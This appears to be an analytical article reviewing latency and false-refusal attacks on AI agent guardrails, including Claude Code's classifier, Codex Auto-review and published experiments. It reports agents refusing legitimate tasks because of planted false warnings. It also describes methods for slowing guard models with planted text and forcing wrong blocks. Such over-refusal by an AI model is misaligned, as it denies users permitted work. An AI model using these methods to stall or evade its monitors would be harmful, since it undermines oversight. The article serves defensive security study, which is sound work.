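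Occasional errors would almost never reach these limits. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probability of three independent wrong blocks in a row is about one in 16 million, and 20 wrong blocks would take about 5,000 checks on average. If a session reaches either limit, the cause is therefore probably persistent. Anthropic's usual explanation is that the classifier lacks information about the organisation's systems, such as which servers the organisation trusts. Planted text that made the classifier reject a needed action could have the same effect. Three such blocks would have ended an unattended run under the March rule, whereas the current rule lets the run continue, though it may spend hours without being able to finish.

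### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

Codex uses a sandbox to keep the number of model checks low. By default, the agent can read files, edit within a permitted folder and run local commands there without review. Auto-review, Codex's counterpart to the classifier, checks only requests to go beyond those limits, such as network access or edits outside the folder.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review examined the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted a user.

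The reviewer in that account is GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. OpenAI describes no one-token stage before it, so every reviewed action seems to need a reasoning model. Reviewed actions made up 7.2% of all actions in the snapshot. Claude Code's 8.5% is probably a share of only the calls that remained after the exempt steps. Anthropic hasn't published the share of all actions that reach its classifier, so the two systems' total numbers of written analyses can't be compared.

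Wrong refusals are rare in both systems. Auto-review refused 0.9% of a sample of internal requests that users had approved, compared with a wrong-refusal rate of 0.4% for Claude Code. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, and Claude Code's March version caught 83% of real ones. The test sets differ too much for either comparison to show which check is better.

OpenAI's documentation gives two reasons why a review might take longer than average. The reviewer reads relevant tool outputs, so long outputs add to its input. It can also run its own read-only checks when it lacks context. OpenAI says these checks are rare, but each one requires at least one more round of model output while the main agent waits. The tool outputs can also contain text from outsiders, which the reviewer then reads.

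Codex reacts to repeated denials sooner than Claude Code in some sessions. It stops the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The second rule counts only recent reviews, so it doesn't stop a long task merely because denials add up over time. An agent with a steady 5% denial rate would on average reach Claude Code's limit of 20 total denials after 400 checks, but it would probably never have ten denials among 50 reviews in Codex.

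Codex reports a review timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), a practitioner's guide to the feature, shows the action as denied after a timeout, so Codex apparently fails closed as well.

To reduce the number of reviews, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a scratch folder to the permitted locations or allowing a specific command such as a test run. It advises against allowing every command that begins with "python", for the same reason that Claude Code suspends such rules.

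Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July 2026. The test used 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, in which attackers planted instructions meant to make the agents leak data or commit fraud. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a check, the rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that worked without it, but auto mode had almost none to stop because the Claude models already resisted nearly all of them. OpenAI has since released a newer version. The published results don't include times.

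### Waiting for a model instead of a person

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how long its checks take, either on average or for the slowest 1%. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI monitors the added latency, but give no figure. Both companies have published how much less often their agents stop for human input. Codex does so about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default, according to Vorwerck.

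Those are reasonable measures for somebody who used to approve each command. An approval prompt is also a synchronous check, and it may hold up the agent for hours if the user has left the room. Reviewers who answer promptly often don't read carefully. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and 13.6% caught it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers might have taken more care on their own projects, but the gap is large. On this comparison, a check that takes several seconds would still usually save time and catch more dangerous commands than asking the user.

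However, about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to the August announcement. For those users, the classifier adds delay to work that previously ran without stopping for permission prompts.

If 7.2% of Codex's actions on ordinary tasks need review and each review takes 3.3 seconds, as AgentBouncer's decisions did with another OpenAI model, review adds roughly 24 seconds to a task of 100 actions. A long transcript or a busy server could make the delay much longer. A similar estimate for Claude Code isn't possible without knowing how many actions reach the classifier.

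Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes than those who don't, but the adopters may have been heavier users anyway. Even if auto mode caused the whole difference, the figure would combine the time saved on prompts with the time lost to checks.

Neither company has also published how check times change under heavy load, when many agents request checks at once, or what share of checks ends without a verdict. According to Anthropic's error guide, the service tracks capacity separately for each model. When Claude Code sends its own checks, they go to Sonnet 5 by default, whatever model the agent uses. An agent running on the larger Opus model therefore needs both models to be available, and an overload of Sonnet could block its commands while the agent still responds normally.

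### Reported outages

Users have reported failures of this kind. *`temporarily unavailable` が出て Bash や Edit が止まるときに見ること* (claudehowto, 2026), a Japanese blog post of 7 September, summarises a bug report in which the classifier was intermittently unavailable. The same shell command could fail and then succeed a few seconds later, and a trivial command sometimes ran while a script in the same session didn't.

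Later that month, users described longer interruptions under server-side review. *No verdict (error) が出て auto mode が止まるときに見えているもの* (claudehowto, 2026), a post of 28 September, describes bursts of failures at six times between 06:32 and 12:55 UTC, affecting routine Git commands, tests and file edits. The turn stopped after ten responses without a verdict, as the documentation describes.

A companion post, *The server-side auto mode classifier gave no verdict (error)* (claudehowto, 2026), covers two further bug reports in which reading files still worked but edits, shell commands and browser actions failed. Several users resumed work by switching auto mode off, which also removed the automatic check. An outage of a fail-closed guardrail can therefore still leave actions without a model's review.

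Some of these reports don't fit the documented decision order. Users wrote that even a command to list a directory failed, even though it matched an allow rule that should have approved it before any review. The blog's author relied on users' accounts and didn't reproduce the fault, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed a cause. Still, several people independently described the same error message, and it matches one in Anthropic's error guide.

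Anthropic's general outage on 29 September, by contrast, also affected the agents' own models, so a separate guardrail fault would have made little difference. *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (Anthropic, 2026) records errors across the company's main products from 14:00 UTC, with most services back by 14:59. An outage that affects only the safety check is a stronger argument against synchronous review, because the agent could otherwise have kept working.

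Hosted checks from other companies fail as well. On 27 October, Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reported intermittent failures in the unsafe-topic detection of a service that screens traffic to AI applications. Cloudflare didn't state in its first notices, posted within three minutes, whether the service had blocked the affected requests or let them through unchecked, so customers couldn't tell from them whether the fault had reduced safety or availability. The service screens text and doesn't approve agents' commands, so the incident isn't evidence that agents stalled.

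None of these reports attributes a failure to an attack, but an attack would be hard to rule out, since users see the same timeout or missing verdict whether a server has broken down or an attacker has overloaded it. The operators could tell the difference from the length of each check, the text that preceded it and the user accounts it came from, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such data.

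## Experiments that make the check run long

The evidence that outsiders can deliberately slow a guardrail comes from experiments. The most detailed are by Zhou and colleagues, published in June 2026. They adapted the older idea of giving a language model text that makes it waste computation.

### Earlier attacks on general-purpose models

*Chatter Attack* (2026), a recent example, traces the idea to Shumailov and colleagues, who looked for inputs that increase a model's energy use and response time. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such input raised a translation system's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

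A language model stops writing when it produces an end-of-output token, and several later attacks make that token less likely. One of them, Engorgio, made open models write about 2 to 13 times as much when the attacker had full access to the model, but only 1.5 to 2.5 times as much when the attacker reused the same text on a related model. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues) and *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describe attacks that don't need access to the model's internals. ThinkTrap targets models that reason before they answer. According to Gu and colleagues, it uses 50 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

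In most of these attacks, the attackers send the text to the model themselves, so the provider can limit their accounts. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) instead hides an unrelated, laborious problem in a document that the model consults while answering another user's question. On one set of questions, OpenAI's o1 went from about 160 reasoning tokens per question to 7,440, a 46-fold increase. It still answered every question correctly, so a user would notice only the delay. *OTora* applies the same idea to agents, making them reason longer or call more tools while still completing the task.

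Zhou and colleagues tried six of the earlier methods, including Engorgio, Crabs, ThinkTrap and OverThink, on a guardrail. Its written analysis became only 1.11 to 1.20 times as long. They attribute this to guardrails inspecting an unrelated puzzle rather than trying to solve it.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Zhou and colleagues ran it on only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has no separate reasoning mode, although several of the six methods target models that do. They could also reproduce only part of two methods whose code wasn't public. Kumar and colleagues also saw little effect from ReasoningBomb, another of the six. In their test, it increased o1's reasoning by a factor of 1.12, compared with 14.6 for their own attack. Gu and colleagues, however, cite six to seven times as many tokens for ReasoningBomb as for benign queries. The methods' effects seem to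 depend heavily on the set-up, so a guardrail that runs on a reasoning model could be more exposed to them than the figure of 1.20 suggests.

### Text that keeps a guardrail analysing

In the new experiments, the attacker can affect the target only by putting text where an agent might read it, such as a web page, a shared file or a message. The attacker can't see the guardrail's model, its instructions or the user's task, and can't make the agent open the text. Before the attack, the attacker can practise on a substitute guardrail and read everything it writes. The attack succeeds if the real guardrail takes far longer than on a comparable harmless input, even if it then correctly blocks the action.

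The attack works because reasoning guardrails are instructed, and sometimes trained, to follow a fixed form of analysis in which they consider the possible risks, weigh the evidence and give a verdict. Text that resembles such an analysis can lead the model to keep going as if the extra work were part of its task. Older attacks tried instead to distract the model from its task.

Some of the guardrails fell into loops. Zhou and colleagues found that the average uncertainty per token was 0.132 bits in the loops, half the 0.264 bits in normal analyses. They conclude that the model was filling in a template and no longer reasoning about the action. Any loop produces repetitive, predictable output, so the measurement doesn't show what started these loops. The failure of unrelated puzzles is better evidence for their explanation, but it comes from the single-model comparison.

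Ordinary text on the same subject doesn't seem to be enough to make the check run long. Zhou and colleagues' starting texts produced analyses of about 2,200 characters on Claude 3.5 Haiku, close to the normal length, while the optimised ones produced about 59,000. In the coding-agent tests, each text cost between 7 and 46 cents to produce. At the sample price of $1.50 per million output tokens, the extra reasoning in the most successful of those tests costs the victim an average of about 0.3 cents per action. A 7-cent text would therefore cost its victims more than it cost the attacker after 23 actions, or one or two coding tasks.

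### Eight guard models

Zhou and colleagues first tested the guardrails alone, using recorded situations from AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and a third benchmark, AgentHarm, which contains openly harmful tasks. They tested two versions of the attack on each benchmark, giving six results for each model.

| Guard model | Growth of the analysis | Longest analysis, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard-8B | 40–50× | 47,736 |
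| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40–63× | 80,803 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13–34× | 56,117 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17–28× | 61,981 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19–26× | 521,697 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17–24× | 19,987 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15–24× | 38,644 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18–24× | 28,872 |

The attack worked on every model, including three whose internals are secret. Zhou and colleagues developed the texts on a substitute model, TS-Guard-8B, and the texts transferred to seven others. This is strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know which model the target uses. The count of eight additional models in the paper's introduction includes TS-Guard-8B.

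The attacker doesn't need to know the guardrail's exact instructions either. The results in the table use the substitute guardrail's instructions, which makes the attack easier. When Zhou and colleagues gave three of the models two other published sets of instructions, the analyses stayed about as long. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrote 53,000 to 65,000 characters with each of the three sets.

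The growth factor is a poor guide to how long anyone would wait. On AgentDojo, the first version of the attack made Qwen3.5-9B's analysis 23 times longer and GPT-4o-mini's 21 times longer. But Qwen's analysis is normally about 21,000 characters long, and GPT-4o-mini's is about 700. At four characters per token and 10 milliseconds per token, the attacked check would take 20 minutes on Qwen and 35 seconds on GPT-4o-mini. An operator can therefore limit the damage by choosing a guard whose analyses are normally short.

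These times are estimates because Zhou and colleagues measured length in characters in this part of the study, although the paper's summary describes the results as growth in tokens. Character counts are a reasonable proxy for computation when the texts are similar, but they leave out the time needed to read the input and any hidden reasoning the provider doesn't return.

In 20 of the 48 results, the model repeated itself more than ten times, and Zhou and colleagues expect that only a limit on output length would have stopped it. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack reaches such a limit, the growth factor mostly reflects the operator's settings. Doubling the limit roughly doubles the factor, even if the attack stays the same.

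Some of the models were also old. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and Anthropic's auto mode doesn't support Claude 3 models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI uses any of the eight models to check actions in its coding agent.

Newer models aren't necessarily harder to slow down. Kumar and colleagues ran their attack on several generations of models. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens on the same questions, but under attack o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 1,710 under attack, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900. These models were answering questions, not checking actions, so the trend may not carry over to guardrails.

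### Agents that share a guardrail

Zhou and colleagues then attacked guardrails in four working agent systems, using different texts for each. The largest delay occurred in a team of agents built with LangGraph, a widely used framework. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and worked on 25 tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare. A separate model, Qwen3.5-Flash, checked the messages between them by writing an analysis and then a harmfulness rating.

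One check took 730.8 seconds (more than 12 minutes), 148 times its normal time of about five seconds.

Most of the attacked checks were much faster than the 12-minute one. The text could enter the system by four routes, and the average slowdown ranged from 1.6 to 10.3 times, depending on the route. On the route with the 12-minute check, the average was 8.0. If that average covers each of the 25 tasks once, the other 24 checks took only about 2.2 times as long as normal. Average token use rose 12.3 times in healthcare tasks but 1.3 times in legal ones. The attack was therefore unreliable, but by the queueing arithmetic given earlier, a few very long checks can do more harm than many slightly slow ones.

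The longest outputs exceeded 82,000 tokens, about 116 times the normal length, and stopped only at the configured limit. A limit of 4,096 tokens would have capped them at about six times the normal length, but the check might then have ended without a verdict.

When agents work together, one poisoned document can cause several long checks. In one arrangement, an agent passed the document to three specialists, which caused three long checks. In another, four agents worked in sequence with a check between each agent and the next, so the delays added up.

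The third arrangement tested whether the attack harms agents that never receive the text. Four workers shared one guardrail, and one of them handled poisoned material. The system's throughput fell by 23.3%, and the other three workers waited between 113 and 146 seconds. This is the study's only direct measurement of harm to agents that never read the poisoned material.

The workers in this test used the guardrail one at a time, which is enough to explain why a long check delayed the others, even if the server had plenty of free memory. The result applies directly to small installations that run one check at a time, but not to servers that batch requests and have memory to spare, like the one Wang and colleagues tested.

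The throughput figure is also smaller than the rest of the description suggests. If the poisoned worker had finished nothing and the other three had carried on normally, throughput would have fallen by 25%. The other three therefore seem to have lost time but completed most of their work. Zhou and colleagues write that the poisoned worker used more than 12 minutes of the guardrail's time, but don't explain why the others waited only about two minutes. The waits may be averages over several requests.

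### A coding agent that rates its own actions

For coding, Zhou and colleagues used OpenHands, an open-source agent without a separate guard model. The model that chooses an action also rates the action's risk as low, medium or high in the same output. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and worked on real software issues from SWE-bench, in projects where the researchers had planted text.

Three ways of planting the attack lengthened the model's reasoning by average factors of 25.9, 11.9 and 5.5, and the largest single increase was by a factor of 36.3. Here the attack also slows the agent's choice of action, because the same model both chooses actions and checks them.

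These averages probably rest on very few tasks. According to the text, there were 20 tasks, but the results table gives the number in which reasoning more than tripled as three out of three, two out of three and one out of three. These can't be simplified fractions of the full set, because a third of 20 isn't a whole number. The other figures also fit a sample of three. In the weakest condition, the largest increase was 13.2 and the average was 5.5, which would leave an average of about 1.7 for the other two tasks. The test shows that large increases are possible in a coding agent, but it is too small to give a typical value.

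The attack reportedly raises the guardrail's time on a single coding-agent task from about 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes. These figures appear to come from multiplication rather than a timed run. A normal action took 9.2 seconds, so 15 actions would take 138 seconds, and multiplying that by 25.9 gives 59.6 minutes.

Multiplying the whole 9.2 seconds by 26 probably overstates the delay. The model wrote only about 84 reasoning tokens in that time, which would normally take a second or two. The rest presumably went into reading the conversation and writing the action, neither of which needs to grow 26-fold. If only the reasoning grows, each action needs about 2,090 extra tokens. Over 15 actions, that adds about five minutes at 10 milliseconds per token, or 16 minutes at 30 milliseconds. This is far less than an hour, but still a serious delay for a task whose checks normally take a little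 over two minutes.

The web-agent test has a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues' figures give a total of 21 minutes for 15 guardrail calls, or about 87 seconds each, but they describe a single call that takes 21 minutes when it should take 10 seconds.

Once the text is part of a coding project, it can also affect every later session, including those of other developers, until somebody removes it. Zhou and colleagues infer this from how projects are shared. They didn't run repeated sessions to measure it.

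### Three checks for every action

The fourth system was a desktop agent protected by ShieldAgent, a guardrail that makes three separate checks of each action. It verifies that the action refers to something on the screen, compares the action with the safety policy, and assesses the state the computer would be in afterwards. All three checks use the same observations, so one planted text reaches all of them.

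Normally, the three checks together produced 504 tokens and took 12.4 seconds. Under attack, they produced 9,284 tokens, 18.4 times as many, and took 178.6 seconds. Two of the three reached their 4,096-token limit.

The 18.4-fold increase required more than planted text. ShieldAgent's model has had extra training to write a short analysis, give its answer and stop, so Zhou and colleagues forced it to continue past that point. An attacker who can only publish a web page or send a message can't do that, and the paper's description of the attacker rules out any control over how the guardrail runs. The increase therefore shows what could happen if an attacker gained control of the serving software, or if the operator configured it badly.

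Without that step, the result is encouraging for defenders. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuned guardrails of this kind resist planted text because they have learned to produce short output. The team tested only one such model, and TS-Guard-8B, another specialised guardrail, was among the most vulnerable. Specialised training therefore doesn't protect a guardrail in general, although training for short output may.

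The paper's introduction lists peak growth in delay of 36.3, 148, 131 and 18 times for the four systems, but the first and last figures are for growth in tokens. The desktop agent's delay grew 14.4 times, and the results for the coding agent don't include a measured delay under attack.

### From a slow check to a slow task

An agent also spends time on its own reasoning and tools, so a task slows down less than its checks do. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If checks normally take up a share $w$ of the total time and the attack makes them $A$ times as long, the whole task becomes longer by a factor of

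$$1 + w\,(A - 1).$$

In the Safety Sentry test, checks took about 30% of the time for each step. If they took 13 to 63 times as long, the task would take about 4.5 to 19 times as long. In the StepGuard test, checks took 7% of the total time, and the same attack would make the task 1.9 to 5.5 times as long. Zhou and colleagues tested neither guard, so these figures only illustrate the range. They also assume that the attack text is present in every check. If the agent reads it halfway through the task, the added delay is half as large.

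Operators therefore have some protection if they run slow agents or few checks. The formula doesn't cover delays to other agents waiting for the same guardrail, which depend on the queue.

Gu and colleagues repeat the guardrail study's main figures in their survey without retesting them. No independent replication or detailed reply seems to have appeared since June. The basic effect is fairly convincing because it recurred across eight models and three benchmarks, but the largest numbers come from single cases, small samples or multiplication.

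### Whether the attack would reach Claude Code or Codex

Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate classifier to judge the agent's actions, so the OpenHands result doesn't apply to it. Zhou and colleagues group the two together as systems in which the agent's own model judges its actions, but they cite Anthropic's February 2025 announcement of Claude Code, which came out more than a year before auto mode existed.

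The results for separate guardrails don't apply directly to Claude Code either. In those tests, the planted text reached the guardrail because it read what the agent had read. The requests that Claude Code itself sends to its classifier leave out tool results, so planted text can't reach the classifier by the route that Zhou and colleagues tested.

Some outside text can still reach the classifier indirectly, through the project's instruction file, a subagent's report or a command that repeats something the agent found. It would make the check run long only if it survived in a form that still affects the classifier and made the one-token first stage flag the action. Nobody has published a test of this.

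With server-side review, the server already has the tool results because the agent's model needs them. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether the reviewing model reads them too, so the tested attack may still work there.

Claude Code's probe for planted instructions does read tool results. Anthropic hasn't said how much text it generates or how long it takes. If it only returns a score, as many such scanners do, an attacker would have no analysis to lengthen.

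Codex is closer to the set-up in the experiments, since its reviewer receives relevant tool outputs and runs on a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues mention Codex as an example of automatic approval but didn't test its reviewer. Its exposure depends on how the reviewer selects tool outputs and how long it is allowed to reason, and OpenAI hasn't described either in detail.

An attacker can also slow the agent instead of the check. Kumar and colleagues did this to three coding agents by planting their laborious problems in material that the agents used for small programming tasks. Reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 3.9 to 4.3 in Codex, 1.1 to 2.8 in Claude Code and 10 to 13 in OpenCode, an open-source agent. Each agent ran on a different model (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.6, respectively), so the differences could come from the agents or the models. All the finished programs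 passed their tests.

Most of the extra work by Codex and Claude Code was in their ordinary output, because they wrote additional files to solve the planted problem. Claude Code's output rose from about 2,500 tokens to between 5,300 and 10,500. At 10 milliseconds per token, that adds about 30 to 80 seconds to a task.

If the agent runs one of those additional files, the command may need approval, so the planted problem can add checks even when it can't make any single check longer. Kumar and colleagues counted tokens, not approvals, so the size of this effect is unknown.

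## Experiments that make the check refuse harmless requests

A guardrail can also deny service by wrongly classifying a harmless action as unsafe, which blocks the user's work however quickly the check runs. Even a one-token classifier is vulnerable to this, and limits on output length don't help.

Wrong refusals usually harm fewer people than long checks, because a refusal affects only the user whose request or transcript contains the attacker's material, while a long check can delay every agent that shares the guardrail. The most successful attacks that cause wrong refusals also require the attacker to have a copy of the guard model's weights, whereas Zhou and colleagues' attackers could practise on a substitute model.

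An attack that makes checks run long shows up on the operator's dashboards as longer outputs, longer waits and higher server load. An attack that causes wrong refusals doesn't raise any of these, and may even lower the load because blocked requests never reach the main model. Only the number of refusals rises, which an operator could mistake for the guardrail correctly blocking harmful requests.

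An average refusal rate over all users may hide a small number of deliberately caused refusals. Suppose a service checks 10,000 harmless actions a day and wrongly blocks about 40 of them, which is the 0.4% rate in Anthropic's March test. If ten of the checks contain material that always causes a refusal, the total rises to about 50, an increase that could easily be chance. Counting refusals by session or by document would reveal the problem much sooner.

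### Altered prompt templates

The first attacks to deny service through refusals targeted systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single "blocker" document in the collection could make the model refuse to answer a particular question. A few months later, in October 2024, *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) first described attacks that exploit the false positives of separate guardrails.

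In the main scenario that Zhang and colleagues consider, a program on the user's computer adds a saved template to every request before sending it. The attacker changes this template by exploiting a flaw in the program or by persuading the user to download a malicious template. The guardrail then rejects the user's ordinary questions because of the added text. Zhang and colleagues argue that a short addition to a template is harder to notice than a crash, which an attacker with this much access could also cause.

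The experiments tested three generations of Llama Guard on harmless general questions, programming and maths problems, logic puzzles and reading exercises. They also tested Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which had no separate guardrail in this test, so any refusals came from the models themselves. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused.

| Model | Attacker's access to the model | Text at the end of the request | Text at a random place |
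|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | weights | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | weights | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | weights | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | queries only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | weights | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | queries only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | queries only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

The added texts were short, mostly 10 to 60 characters, and many looked like nonsense. Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to fool. Averaged over the seven settings where the attacker had the model's weights, the attack's success rate was 76% for the first version and 93% for the third.

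When attackers lacked the target model's weights, their success depended on how closely the target resembled a model they could study. Texts prepared on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to reject 65.8% of requests and the original Llama Guard 27.8%, but GPT-4o refused only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects GPT-4o, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage, and its greater capability or different training could explain the result equally well.

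Zhang and colleagues also tried corrupting the model through fine-tuning, additional training that adapts a model to a task. An insider or a supplier of training data could do this. After fine-tuning with 20 poisoned examples, and with a trigger sentence in the template, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tried two defences. One randomly alters the input so that the attacker's carefully chosen text loses its effect, and the other adds text to counteract it. These reduced the attack's success rate to roughly 40%, but in normal use the guardrail then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 10%, an agent whose task needs 20 checks would have an 88% chance of at least one wrong block with no attacker present. The researchers advise users who see many failed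 requests to inspect the whole pipeline by hand, since removing the altered template ends the attack.

### Images that look harmless

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made image guardrails reject ordinary photographs. The attacker makes small changes to the pixels of a picture, such as a street scene, and publishes it. When someone else uploads the picture to an image editor or a chatbot with a request of their own, the guardrail rejects the request as unsafe. Shi and colleagues call this a "logical" denial-of-service, in contrast to attacks that exhaust computing resources.

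The experiments tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM on 100 photographs from each of two collections. The attacker had the guard's weights but didn't know what the user would ask. A model wrote ten realistic requests for each picture, none of which the attacker used to prepare it. With pixel changes of up to about 6% of the brightness range, the attack succeeded in 76–86% of cases, depending on the guard and the collection. Halving the permitted change lowered this only to 70–81%. The guards rejected at most 0.4% of the unaltered pictures.

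The attack succeeded in 95–99% of cases when the user's request matched one that the attacker had prepared for, so rewording a request helps the user a little. Changing the guard model helps much more. Pictures prepared for one guard worked on the others in only 0.7–3.7% of cases, which Shi and colleagues attribute to differences in the guards' image-processing components. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite for long analyses, where text prepared on one model worked on seven others. An operator that keeps the weights of an image guard secret, or trains its own guard, therefore gets real protection from this attack.

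ShieldVLM, which writes out its reasoning about an image before judging it, was slightly more resistant than the other guards, but the attack still succeeded in 76–77% of cases at the larger limit. Written reasoning evidently doesn't prevent wrong refusals when the attacker has altered the image.

The attacker can also choose which violation the guard reports. In tests on two of the guards, 77–81% of pictures received the intended false label, such as violent crime or sexual content. A service that suspends accounts after repeated violations could therefore suspend a user who did nothing wrong.

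Simple image processing made the attack somewhat less successful. Against Llama Guard 3 Vision at the smaller limit, the attack's success rate fell from 78.4% to 71.2% with JPEG compression, 67.0% with blurring and 61.4% with averaging of neighbouring pixels. These steps take little compute, but the figures don't show whether they make the guard worse at recognising unsafe images.

An agent that controls a desktop receives screenshots, so a picture on a web page could reach its guardrail. The browser might shrink or crop the picture first, and Shi and colleagues didn't test whether the effect survives these changes.

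### False warnings in ordinary language

Attacks that require the guard model's weights pose little threat to the checks in Claude Code or Codex, because those weights are secret. Plain text that describes a false danger is a more realistic threat, although the evidence for it comes from models that refuse requests themselves, not from separate guard models.

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted openly harmful text in document collections and made GPT-4 refuse 25–79% of legitimate questions, depending on the collection. This attack rarely works on newer models. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, repeated it on GPT-5.2, only 2.0–5.6% of questions failed.

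The TabooRAG attack made GPT-5.2 refuse 68.5–94.5% of harmless questions. Each planted document presents the subject of the question as restricted or dangerous, and gives the model no instructions. A filter that looks for planted instructions therefore found little to remove. Because models from different companies have learned to refuse similar things, documents prepared on one model also worked on others, without access to the target. Asking a model to double-check each refusal lowered the attack's success rate on one set of questions from 76.3% to only 75.9%, since the document gave the second check the same plausible reason to refuse. However, the attacker has to prepare a document for each question, and predicting an agent's next action may be harder than predicting a common question.

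*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) provides the closest evidence on agents. Xiao added a false compliance warning from an unverified source to material that agents read during office tasks, such as preparing and sending documents. Across 51 tasks, Xiao measured how often an agent completed a task without the warning but failed it with the warning. Instructing the agents to put caution first made all three more vulnerable.

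| Agent's model | Normal instructions | Told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The cautious instruction also lowered GPT-5.4's success on clean tasks from 88% to 71%, so the warning did not cause all of its failures. Gemini completed 96% of clean tasks under both instructions, so testing it only on clean tasks would not have revealed its weakness.

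Xiao then told the agents where each record came from and instructed them to check a warning against official records before obeying it. On 15 document-analysis tasks with false warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious instruction to 100%, DeepSeek's from 27% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. On 16 publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 38% and Gemini 75%, less than the 50% and 81% they completed with no special instruction. The samples are small, but verification seems mainly to restore completions that the cautious instruction had prevented.

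In these tests the agent itself declined to act. A separate guardrail that reads the warning could also block the action, particularly if its instructions favour blocking. Anthropic instructs the first stage of its check this way, but the check blocks an action only if the second stage agrees. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that plants false warnings for a separate guardrail that checks an agent's actions.

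### Wrong blocks in a long task

Long tasks run into wrong blocks even without an attacker. If each check wrongly blocks a harmless action with independent probability $q$, the chance of at least one wrong block in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

At the 0.4% false-positive rate, a task with 200 checks has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block and a 19% chance of two or more. Reducing the 55% to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about one in 3,900, roughly a sixteenth of the present rate.

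These isolated errors delay the agent only slightly. The check wrongly blocks an average of 0.8 actions per task, and if each error adds one extra step and check at the Safety Sentry timings, the agent loses about four seconds in a task of nearly 18 minutes.

The rate of wrong blocks also depends on the task. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test in which auto mode wrongly blocked 22 of 111 permissible actions (19.8%) on deliberately ambiguous tasks. If errors were independent at that rate, a session with 50 checks would have about a one-in-four chance of three wrong blocks in a row, enough to make Claude Code pause and ask the user. An operator who sees a run of refusals therefore can't assume an attack, since vague instructions could have the same effect.

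A deliberate attack is more likely to cause a run of refusals, because the attacker's text is still there at the next check, even if the next action is unrelated to it. If each verdict were independent, a text that causes a refusal 83.5% of the time, the rate for Llama Guard 3 with random placement, would cause three in a row 58% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because the same text is present each time. An attacker could therefore trigger the limits on repeated blocks and halt a harmless task.

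That these attacks would also block actions inside a long agent task is an inference, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested this. Zhang and colleagues mention that an agent could pass on a file containing the attacker's text, but they didn't test it. Their attack also worked better on short requests than on long ones, and the longest they used had about 3,000 characters. An agent's transcript can be many times longer, which might weaken the attack. If refusals became frequent, the agent would probably achieve very little, as in Joos and Pradel's test of Llama Guard 4.

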